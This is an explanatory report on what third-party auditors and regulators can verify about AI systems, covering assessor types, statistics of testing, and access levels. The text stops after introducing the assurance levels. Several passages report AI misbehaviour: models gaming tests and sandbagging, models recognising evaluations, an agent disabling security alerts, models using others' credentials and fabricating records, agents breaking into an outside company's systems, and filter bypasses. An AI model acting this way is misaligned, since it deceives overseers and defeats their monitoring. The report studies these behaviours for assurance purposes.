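# Third-party audits and regulator-led assessments of AI systems: what each can verify

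## Who assesses AI systems and what the terms mean

An AI model is a program that a developer has trained on large amounts of data. An AI system is the model together with the software around it, such as the filters that screen users' requests. Developers test their own models. Private firms, non-profit research groups, regulators, and institutes that governments have founded since 2023 to study AI also test them. Some of these outsiders work in the developer's offices and can read its source code, while others can use only the product that any customer can buy.

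Much of the recent effort concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than one year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks (standard collections of test tasks). An unchanged model can therefore drop out of the category as other models improve.

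A company knows its own product best and can see all of it, but it may judge itself leniently, which is a long-standing reason to bring in outside assessors. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, acknowledges both points. The agency considered internal testing of AI more mature than independent testing at the time, but still unlikely to be enough by itself.

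### Verification, evaluation, assessment and audit

People in the field often use "verification", "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" interchangeably, so an organisation that has done one can easily seem to have done another. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation is measuring or describing the properties of a system or an organisation, whether or not anyone has made a claim about them. Assessment covers either or both. An audit is an assessment that systematically checks an organisation's claims or practices, usually against some standard.

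Suppose a developer announces that its model refuses requests for help with chemical weapons.

To verify this claim, an assessor must first make it specific enough to be true or false. The assessor and the developer need to agree on which version of the model, which requests and which languages the claim covers, whether a vague or wrong answer counts as a refusal, and how many failures in a thousand the developer would still describe as "refuses". The assessor then sends the requests and reports whether the results match the claim.

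An evaluator can test a model without starting from a developer's claim about it. The evaluator might measure how much further someone with no chemistry training gets with the model than with a search engine, or test how the model responds when a user splits one dangerous question into ten harmless-looking ones. The findings can be alarming even if the developer's claim is true, since a model that refuses every direct request may still help a patient user who hides the purpose.

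An auditor examines more of the company, comparing what the developer does with a standard, which could be a regulation, an industry norm or the developer's own published safety policy. For the refusal claim, the auditor would want the original test records and proof that the developer tested the version it released. The auditor would also ask whether the filter runs for every customer or only for some, and who has the authority to release a model that has failed. None of this can be seen in the model's answers, so Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as including deep access to non-public information. They also propose four "assurance levels" to tell readers how much confidence a given audit deserves.

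Some audits are much narrower than others and only check the developer's claims. For these, NTIA considers it enough to ask whether the system suits its purpose and whether its processes, controls and performance are as the developer says. According to NTIA, a fuller audit also covers how far the developer has reduced the risks, the quality of the data, the state of the documentation, and whether someone with real authority who did not build the system has reviewed it. Two auditors can therefore both report no problems after doing very different amounts of work.

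Strictly speaking, a third-party audit is one done by a body that is neither the developer nor the state. A regulator-led assessment is one in which a public authority tests a model, inspects a company or reviews its documents, and has the legal power to act on what it finds. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" more broadly, to include exploratory evaluation, routine monitoring and work by the state or by the developer's own staff.

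### Four types of assessor

Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes to work out who should check advanced AI. The regimes, most of them in high-risk American industries, include aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, medical software and company accounts. The researchers sort auditors into four types and draw on earlier auditing research to describe the typical strengths and weaknesses of each.

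| Type of assessor | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public body | Works under public scrutiny | Inflexible | Builds up if the public cares about the issue | Has security clearances and legal mandates |
| Publicly appointed auditor | Must do good work to win the next appointment | Public tendering makes them inflexible | Specialist | Depends on security clearance |
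| Auditee-selected auditor | Has reason to be lenient if it wants the client back | Flexible | Specialist | Depends on security clearance |
| Internal auditor | Serves the company's private interests | Available at once | Knows the product | Already inside |

The same firm, with the same staff, could fit both the second and third rows. The rows differ only in who chooses the firm, and therefore in what kind of work gets it chosen again.

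In AI, the internal and auditee-selected types are the easiest to find. OpenAI runs its own tests of whether its models behave as intended. In November 2026, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that OpenAI had chosen to examine its models from within the company. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual team members, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The voluntary accord that the heads of leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 relies on the same two types. The signatories promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with a committee to oversee the internal teams from January 2027, according to the Czech news article *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

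Publicly appointed auditors are rarer, but the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf.

The table describes ideal types, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. They did not measure how well any of the nine regimes works, and they note that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest in practice, for example because they also sell consulting. They also left out assessors whom nobody appoints, such as academics and campaign groups, because they were studying audits that regulators demand. That omission is fairly large for AI, since anyone with an account can test a released model, and some groups that work with developers also test models without the developers' involvement.

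### Three stages, which different parties can hold

Stein and colleagues divide every audit into three stages: developing the methods and rules, collecting evidence according to them, and judging that evidence and writing the report.

In the first stage of an audit that uses a benchmark, for example, the auditor chooses or builds test tasks that fit the audit's purpose. This may require experts on the model, on testing methods and on the danger in question, such as biological weapons. In the second stage, the auditor runs the model on the tasks, which can take a good deal of engineering because the test data need preparing and the testing software has to connect to the model. In the third stage, the auditor decides what the scores mean, whether more tests are necessary and what the developer should fix.

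One organisation can develop an audit, collect the evidence and judge it, but often several share these tasks. For cybersecurity at American nuclear plants, all the parties help develop the audit, public bodies and the plants' own staff collect the evidence, and public bodies judge it. For radio devices such as phones, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Stein and colleagues attribute the difference largely to how much harm is possible, how sensitive the information is and how many products need checking, and they base a three-step rule for AI on these factors.

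A current AI example comes from Transluce, a research lab and one of the four groups at OpenAI. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review tests that OpenAI developed and ran. The tests check for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI handled the first two stages, and Transluce comes in at the third to judge how well the tests capture these behaviours.

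"An independent body assessed the model" can mean that the body wrote the test, collected the evidence, judged the results, or did some combination of these, with the developer doing the rest. A developer that writes the test can leave out the hard questions. If it collects the evidence, it can submit a more cautious version of the model than the one it sells, and if it judges the results, it can set a low pass mark. An honest outsider at one stage does not necessarily correct a fault at another, because someone who faithfully runs a badly designed test will still get accurate figures about the wrong thing.

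### Testing institutes, regulators and the main private bodies

A regulator has legal powers to act on what it finds. Depending on the statute, it may demand documents, enter premises, impose fines or keep a product off the market. A government testing institute is also part of the state and may employ better specialists, but it has no power of its own to compel access or stop a release, so it tests what developers agree to show it.

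The Associated Press compares US AI testing with car safety regulation in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The US body that tests AI models does not set such standards for them.

That body has had three names. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. It is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as its official description is titled by NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. The new name matches a late September 2026 executive order in which Trump told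 federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order covers the same technology as before, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

CAISI's task is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and help industry write voluntary standards. NIST lists no enforcement powers among CAISI's functions. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By November 2026, the center had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

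The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, often before release. Such an institute can bring about changes to a product without legal power. Brundage and colleagues report that testing before release by the British and American institutes identified safety problems, which the developers then addressed. Those developers had agreed to the testing and were willing to fix the problems, so these cases provide little evidence about what happens when a developer is unwilling.

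The EU AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator within the European Commission that oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Commission can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model and impose fines.

METR, a private non-profit, evaluates the capabilities and risks of frontier AI models. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR says that it accepts no payment for evaluations it conducts with developers, and that it occasionally tests released models without the developers' involvement. It also declines donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR is a partial exception to the usual arrangement, in which a company chooses and pays its own auditor, because developers do not pay METR but still decide whether to give it access.

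Apollo Research studies "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. When it became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose) in January 2026, it also announced a separate team to build products that monitor AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes how Apollo placed six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether training rewards models for subverting control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The project is an evaluation in the sense above, even if newspapers call it an audit, because these are open questions about how models behave.

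The other two groups working with OpenAI are Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its role is therefore closer to a technical contractor's than an auditor's.

### Four properties and two kinds of error

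These bodies differ in access, independence, competence and authority, all of which affect the value of their findings. Access ranges from black-box (the assessor sees only the model's inputs and outputs), through grey-box (the assessor also sees some internal information, such as the model's reasoning text), to white-box (the assessor sees the code, the internal workings and the "weights", the numerical values that training produces). Independence is freedom from anyone with a stake in the result, usually the developer but also a government that wants its national companies to succeed. Competence is the skill to run the right tests and interpret them correctly, together with the staff, money and computing power to do so. Authority is the power to ensure that the findings lead to action.

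Stein and colleagues use a slightly different list. They count resources separately and leave out authority, because they set enforcement aside for brevity. A comparison of private auditors with regulators has to include authority, since it is the main thing a regulator has that a private auditor lacks.

An assessor with all four properties can still be wrong in two ways. False assurance is a favourable finding about something that is unsafe or breaks the rules, and a false alarm is an unfavourable finding about something that is safe and follows the rules.

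The chemical weapons example shows how easily false assurance comes about. Imagine that the model gives real help in response to one dangerous request in 200, and that an assessor sends it 100 such requests at random. The chance that it refuses every one is (199/200)^100, or about 61%. More often than not, this careful and honest assessor will see a perfect record. With 1,000 requests the chance of a perfect record falls below 1%. But a larger sample is no help if the requests do not resemble what a real attacker would write, or if the model recognises the test and behaves better during it. (The term for such recognition is evaluation awareness, and Apollo Research cites joint work with OpenAI in which it affected how models behaved.)

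False alarms often come from errors in marking the model's answers. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a test, but the person or program marking the answers mistakes 1% of the refusals for help. The assessor will then report ten failures when there were none.

With the evidence held fixed, a stricter pass mark reduces false assurance but increases false alarms. Better evidence can reduce both, but it takes more resources to gather. False assurance mostly hurts users and the public, whereas a false alarm hurts the developer and whoever was waiting for the product, so an auditor who depends on the developer's goodwill has a reason to fear false alarms more. Legal liability has the opposite effect. In finance, an auditor can be liable for false assurance, and NTIA records one suggestion that, if the same applied to AI, auditors should keep as close as possible to yes-or-no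 questions. Such questions leave less room for argument about the auditor's judgement, but they suit a claim like "the filter was on for all customers" far better than "the model is safe".

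## Which claims about an AI system can be verified

An assessor with good records can confirm that a developer tested a model for help with chemical weapons before releasing it. But no finite amount of testing can fully confirm that the model cannot help anyone make a chemical weapon, because that claim covers everything any user could ever get out of the model.

The table sorts the claims that matter most for safety into eight kinds.

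| Claim | What would refute it | Best evidence for it | How firm a favourable finding is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company followed a required process | A skipped step or a backdated record | Original records that agree with system logs and staff interviews | Firm for the cases examined |
| The system reaches a stated score on a defined task | A rerun with a clearly different result | A rerun with the same version and settings | Firm for that task |
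| A dangerous capability is present | Proof that the demonstration was a fluke or a copied answer | One genuine demonstration | Very firm |
| A dangerous capability is absent | One genuine demonstration | Failure despite strong efforts to make the model succeed | Only as firm as the efforts were strong |
| Safeguards resist misuse | One working bypass | Skilled attackers fail within a stated time | Holds for attackers of that skill and patience |
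| The model does not act against instructions | One confirmed case | Tests combined with records of real use | Fair for "rarely", weak for "never" |
| Weights and data are secure | One theft or successful break-in | Working controls and failed attempts to break in | Fair against ordinary criminals, weak against the best attackers |
| Nothing riskier is in use inside the company | One undisclosed model | A full account of the company's computing power | Weak without such an account |

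The last five claims all amount to saying that something does not exist or happen. One counterexample can refute any of them, but supporting evidence can accumulate without proving them.

### Past processes and test scores

Suppose a company's safety policy requires a committee to approve each release after seeing the test results. An auditor can compare the date of the committee's minutes with the release date, and can interview staff to find out whether the committee discussed the results or signed a form afterwards.

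Brundage and colleagues place this kind of finding at the second of their four assurance levels, where auditors spend months at a company, rerun a sample of its internal tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. At the lowest level, which typically takes a few weeks, auditors accept most of the company's statements and cannot tell whether its practice matches its documents. Even the second level assumes that the sampled cases resemble the rest and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. A committee can also follow every step and still approve a dangerous model, so a finding about process is only as useful for safety as the process itself.

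A test score is easy to check if the assessor can run the same version of the model with the same instructions, tools and number of attempts. A developer who counts the best of ten attempts and an assessor who allows only one can get very different scores without either making a mistake. The score is also only an estimate of how the model would do on new questions of the same kind. If a model answers 320 of 400 questions correctly, its score on those questions is exactly 80%, but the estimate for new questions has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

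The estimate fails if the questions and answers were in the model's training data, because the model may be remembering answers instead of working them out. Brundage and colleagues list this problem, known as contamination, among the weaknesses of current benchmark-based assessments. A model can also find the answers during the test. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers online. In both cases the score correctly counts right answers but no longer measures the intended skill. Keeping the questions private helps, but the developer may see them if the test runs on its own computers.

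### Presence and absence of a dangerous capability

A model has a capability if at least one way of using it produces the result. If a model breaks into an isolated test network through an unpublished flaw, it can find and exploit such a flaw. The assessor should still rule out that the testers solved the hard part for the model through their hints. A single success also does not show how often the model succeeds or whether a beginner could get the same result.

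A model lacks a capability only if no way of using it produces the result. An assessor can try only some of those ways, so a finding that a capability is absent depends on how well the assessor chose them. This work, called "elicitation", includes rewriting the instructions, giving worked examples, adding tools, allowing more attempts or more computing time, and training the model further on the task.

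The number of attempts alone can change whether an assessor finds a model capable of a task. If a model has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, an assessor who allows only one will almost certainly see it fail. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, and with 150 attempts it is about 95%. An attacker who can recognise a success and has time for many attempts would regard this model as capable.

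A careful auditor therefore reports the testing effort along with the result. Brundage and colleagues illustrate their lowest assurance level with a statement that the auditors "found no evidence" of reliable help with novel cyberattacks in three weeks of testing through the model's ordinary software interface. They add that such an audit can miss capabilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal. The auditors can support their statement, but their testing would not establish that the model cannot assist with cyberattacks.

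An assessor can strengthen the case that a model lacks a dangerous capability by finding a step that the dangerous activity requires. If the model fails at an easier version of that step after thorough elicitation, it should also fail at the whole activity. The argument is weak if another route avoids the step, or if the easier version is hard for some unrelated reason. Similar arguments appear in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a review of such work, lists a published template for arguing that a model lacks a dangerous cyber capability.

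Even a good finding that a model lacks a capability needs a date. After the release, users may invent better tools or instructions that let the same weights do things they could not do during the assessment.

### What a run of clean results can show

For claims about how often something goes wrong, statistics gives an exact answer under certain conditions. Suppose that a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent of each other. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then

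(1 − *p*)^*n*

To find the 95% upper bound, set this probability equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*. At any higher failure rate, a perfect record would turn up less than one time in 20, so a perfect record is good evidence against such rates. Taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. Therefore *np* ≈ 3, and the bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

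After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1% (the exact figure is 0.994%). One failure in those 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, an assessor needs 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 trials without a failure.

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that handles ten million relevant requests a day would fail about 1,000 times daily. For the rarest and worst outcomes, an assessor would need to show that the rate is much lower, which would take more tests than most budgets allow.

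The calculation also assumes that each trial adds new information. If an assessor writes ten questions and rephrases each one 30 times, the 300 results may be closer to ten independent trials than to 300. With ten clean trials, the exact bound is about 26%.

The more serious assumption is that the tests resemble real use. For example, 2% of real requests might come from long sessions in which the model operates other software, and the model might fail on 20% of those requests. If the test contains only short conversations, the assessor could run 30,000 trials without a failure and correctly calculate an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate for short conversations. The failure rate in real use would be at least 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4%, or 1 in 250, which is 40 times that bound. Running another 30,000 short conversations without a failure would lower the bound but would not change the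 failure rate in real use.

### Safeguards against deliberate misuse

Attackers make the problem worse because they look for requests that work instead of choosing them at random. Once someone finds and shares a wording that gets past a filter, the failure rate for people who use that wording may be close to 100%, even if the filter stopped every request in a random sample.

The resistance of safeguards is better measured by how much effort they withstand. An assessor might report that five specialists worked for 200 hours with full knowledge of the filters and did not find a bypass that worked on most forbidden questions. This result is informative about attackers with similar skills and less time, but less so about thousands of amateurs who share their discoveries, or about an intelligence service.

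Brundage and colleagues take a lesson from penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to break into its own computer systems. The specialists look for unexpected weaknesses and combine several small ones into a serious attack, rather than following a checklist. In AI, an assessor who can switch each filter on and off can also find out whether the model itself refuses a request or only a single filter blocks it. A bypass does not rule out a product permanently, because the developer can repair it once the assessor reports it. Someone then has to test the repaired version, because the earlier results apply only to the old one.

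### Behaviour when the model recognises a test

A claim that a model acts against instructions describes its tendencies, and people can disagree about what counts as a violation. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an agent inside OpenAI that turned off security alerts. A user had told the agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program, and the agent applied this instruction to the monitoring system's notifications. One could call this disobedience or overly literal obedience, so an assessor has to define what counts as a violation before measuring how often violations occur.

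OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of evidence: fixed sets of test tasks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits that search for bad behaviour. According to Infobae, the adversarial audits found models that used other people's credentials to complete tasks and fabricated records without telling the user. These cases are enough to disprove a claim that the models never do such things. Estimating how often they do them is harder, partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

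In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise tests. They showed each model records of test sessions and real conversations and asked which was which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

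The study also illustrates why elicitation matters. When the researchers used a fixed set of questions instead of choosing the best questions for each model, measured recognition fell by up to 0.08, which is more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models. Li and colleagues state that they measured what models can do when asked, not whether models think about tests unprompted or act on their suspicions. The real conversations they used came from public collections, which may differ from any one company's traffic.

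Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness (the ability to tell tests from real use) to nearly the American level within months. A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it has not noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with public weights and found that all of them distinguish internally between tests and real use.

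However, in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), four models did little better than chance at telling the institute's test runs from its staff's real coding sessions, which suggests that realistic tests are possible, at least for models of that generation. But the test runs in this comparison used ordinary tasks, so it does not show that the models would be equally unsuspicious of a scenario that tempts them to sabotage safety research, the behaviour the institute wanted to study. The institute reported only "initial evidence against" such a tendency in an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and acknowledged that evaluation awareness complicated its results.

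Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the change is not always towards better behaviour in the test, which is what people fear. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in a safety test and in similar real situations, and found that all six behaved worse in the test. Infobae reports gaps of roughly 10 to 37 percentage points.

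The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. It measured whether they respected warnings. According to Infobae, models that guessed this succeeded 61% of the time, while models that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions succeeded only 23% of the time, presumably because they mistook a genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then tested this explanation experimentally. Telling models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved their results strongly in opposite directions. The tests matched real situations only approximately, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

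In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 behaved better when told that the environment measured agents' behaviour, as people usually expect. With that line added, the share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from one test environment. Still, if recognising a test can make one model look worse and another look better, an assessor cannot apply a standard correction to test results.

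One possible remedy is to study the model when it has no reason to suspect a test. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited AI companies and who thinks auditors need to sample a model's behaviour then. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right. Samples of real use are the best evidence of how often known failures occur, but they are a poor guide to what a model would do in a rare emergency or with powers it does not yet have.

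Sometimes an assessor should conclude that it cannot tell whether a model is well aligned. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs mentioned suspicions of being tested too often for the results to be reliable. The research behind arguments that a model is well aligned is also new. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* found that none of the work it lists on alignment safety cases had been formally peer reviewed.

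### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test could also do badly on purpose to appear less dangerous than it is. This is called "sandbagging", and it threatens findings that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic considers two routes: people could instruct a model to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, or the model could choose to. The first route requires a dishonest developer, like Volkswagen, which used software to detect tests.

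*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether assessors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides some of its ability in tests. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the ones that did by reading the models' answers, varying the instructions and examining the models' internal activity. It identified one of the two but missed the other, and it wrongly flagged all three honest models.

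The second team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every underperforming model. It also improved some honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

For an assessor who wants to know how dangerous a model is, recovering a hidden ability may matter more than proving that the model hid it. The experiment is encouraging on this point, but the researchers had trained their models to underperform, and a model that did so for its own reasons might be easier or harder to deal with. They also used tasks with clear correct answers, and they offer no statistical guarantees because they tested so few models with a single team of assessors.

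### Security and undisclosed internal use

An assessor who wants to know whether a company's weights are secure can check who has permission to copy them, whether the company logs each access, and whether specialists can break in. These checks can show that particular controls work, but not that the weights haven't already been stolen, because a skilled thief may leave no obvious trace. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have lost research secrets to theft, and there have probably been other cases that are not publicly known. It helps if the security claim specifies the kind of attacker, since defences that stop a criminal group may not stop a foreign intelligence service.

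A developer's claim that it uses nothing riskier internally than its public product is even harder to verify. The developer may use a stronger model, or one with fewer restrictions, for its own research months before customers see it. Testing the public product will not reveal this.

Brundage and colleagues propose "compute accounting", in which an auditor tracks how a company uses its computing hardware and looks for gaps. Suppose a company has 10,000 AI chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If its records account for 97% of that time, the remaining 216,000 chip-hours are equivalent to 300 chips running all month. The auditor can then ask whether that is enough computing power to train a dangerous model.

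The method works only if the auditor knows about all the chips, including any the company rents, and the records are honest. It is better at finding secret training than secret use, because running a finished model can take far less computing power than training it. Brundage and colleagues say that compute accounting is technically difficult and that auditors at the lower assurance levels will probably have to take the company's figures on trust. At their third level, auditors could state that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, but the researchers consider this level very difficult to reach at present.

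### Sound findings about too small a part of the company

An assessor can reach a correct conclusion about one model and then apply it too widely. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", in which an assessor treats part of a company, or a simplified version of it, as enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways this happens.

"Portfolio blindness" occurs when an auditor examines a developer's most visible product and overlooks the others. A developer usually has many models at once, including research versions, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Even if the public product is safe, the auditor can't assume that an internal tool is.

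"Configuration drift" means the system has changed since the assessment, even if the model has not. The developer might connect the model to a new tool, relax a filter, or send some customers' requests to a different model at busy times. Any of these changes can make an accurate report out of date within days. Auditors can partly guard against this by recording a statistical signature of the model's outputs and checking that the model on sale still matches it. The signature would not necessarily reveal changes to the surrounding software, so Brundage and colleagues also want reports to list the conditions their conclusions depend on and to expire when those conditions no longer hold.

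Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination, as when a user gets around a model's refusal by splitting up the request. Conversely, strong filters and monitoring can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities. Testing the model alone could therefore lead to false assurance or a false alarm.

The fourth error concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but leave its training computers or stored weights exposed. A thief who takes the weights can run the model without any of the filters that the auditor tested, so a favourable report on those filters does not apply to the stolen copy.

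Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis, but auditing an entire company takes far more time and access than testing one model. A narrow assessment can still be worth doing if its report names the version, settings and dates it covers, and if readers do not assume its findings apply more widely.

### Limits that every assessor shares and limits that vary

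The 3/*n* bound applies equally to a regulator with a search warrant and a student with an ordinary account. Neither can try every possible instruction, foresee every future attack or be sure that a model behaves normally during a test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) discusses UK proposals for mandatory evaluation and argues that a legal duty to test a system is necessary but not sufficient if the system can conceal its capabilities from evaluators. These problems are not fading as models improve. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests, that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening.

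Other limits depend on how much access and time the assessor has. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, the most effective method required permission to train the models. Transluce has six weeks on site at OpenAI, whereas Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at their third level to last several years.

Legal powers help most with verifying claims about processes and internal use, because the deciding evidence is often in files that the company could otherwise withhold. They help much less with verifying a claim that a system lacks a capability, because even the company may not have found the instructions or tools that would reveal it.

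## Access by contract and access by law

To see more of a model than an ordinary customer can, an assessor needs either the developer's agreement or a law that overrides the developer's refusal. The faults the assessor can find depend on how much access that agreement or law provides.

### What each depth of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that assessors with only black-box access will miss faults and may misunderstand the ones they find. With such access, assessors can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but a refusal is much harder to interpret. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have the knowledge but withhold it, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer.

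Grey-box access can separate some of these explanations. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the finished model, a "railfree" version without the usual restrictions, and the raw chain of thought, which is the unedited text the model writes while working on a task. If the railfree version answers a question that the finished model refuses, the refusal has a cause other than missing knowledge. The chain of thought can also show that a model suspects a test or plans to cheat when its final answer looks ordinary, although it may not include everything that influences the answer.

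Some grey-box arrangements reveal the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. The probability of a whole answer is then the product

*P*(answer) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

where each *p* is the probability of one word given the request and the words before it. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and, having started, completes one particular version of it with probability 0.2. The probability of that answer is 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. An assessor who sends the request 1,000 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it, whereas an assessor with the probabilities can calculate the figure without waiting for the answer to appear. The figure is a minimum for the failure rate, because the model could give the same help in other words. It also requires the assessor to have thought of the harmful answer beforehand.

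With white-box access, the assessor can search for bypasses systematically instead of guessing, using the weights to calculate how each small change in a request would raise or lower the probability of a harmful answer. The assessor can also alter the model's internal activity directly, or train the model a little further to see whether a missing ability comes back.

Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, source code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests, but not the model's weights. An assessor who knows that a developer trained a model on virology papers, for example, knows to test the model on virology.

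Later experiments mostly support the argument. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all discovered the goal, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. But only one team worked without that access, and the experiment doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the data, which may have mattered more.

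Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, studied models from which researchers had tried to remove harmful knowledge. They used five attacks that changed only the request and six that changed the model itself. How well the second kind worked predicted how well new attacks of the first kind would work, and tended to err on the side of caution. Even the best removal methods came undone within 16 steps of further training. An assessor who may tamper with a model can therefore estimate what outsiders might later extract by clever wording alone. (Casper worked on both papers, so this is not a fully independent test of his argument.)

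White-box access does not guarantee correct conclusions. In the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues, assessors who could examine the models' internal activity still accused three honest models of sandbagging.

Developers object that deep access could leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that an assessor can run white-box methods on the developer's machines, through an interface that returns the results but not the weights, or can work in a secure room on site. The second option is close to what the industry now calls an embedded evaluation.

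### When the assessor arrives and for how long

An assessor with full access can still arrive too late to catch a problem. In July 2026, AI agents inside OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, since the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could sabotage its successor months before any customer uses it. The danger also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs.

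Before the embedded pilots, assessors often had only a week or two to test a model. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the dates. METR spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had eight days for two early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. UK AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before Anthropic launched the model. A week leaves little time for the elicitation needed to show convincingly that a model lacks a capability.

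### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine time, access and trust in their AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ mainly in what the auditor has to take the company's word for.

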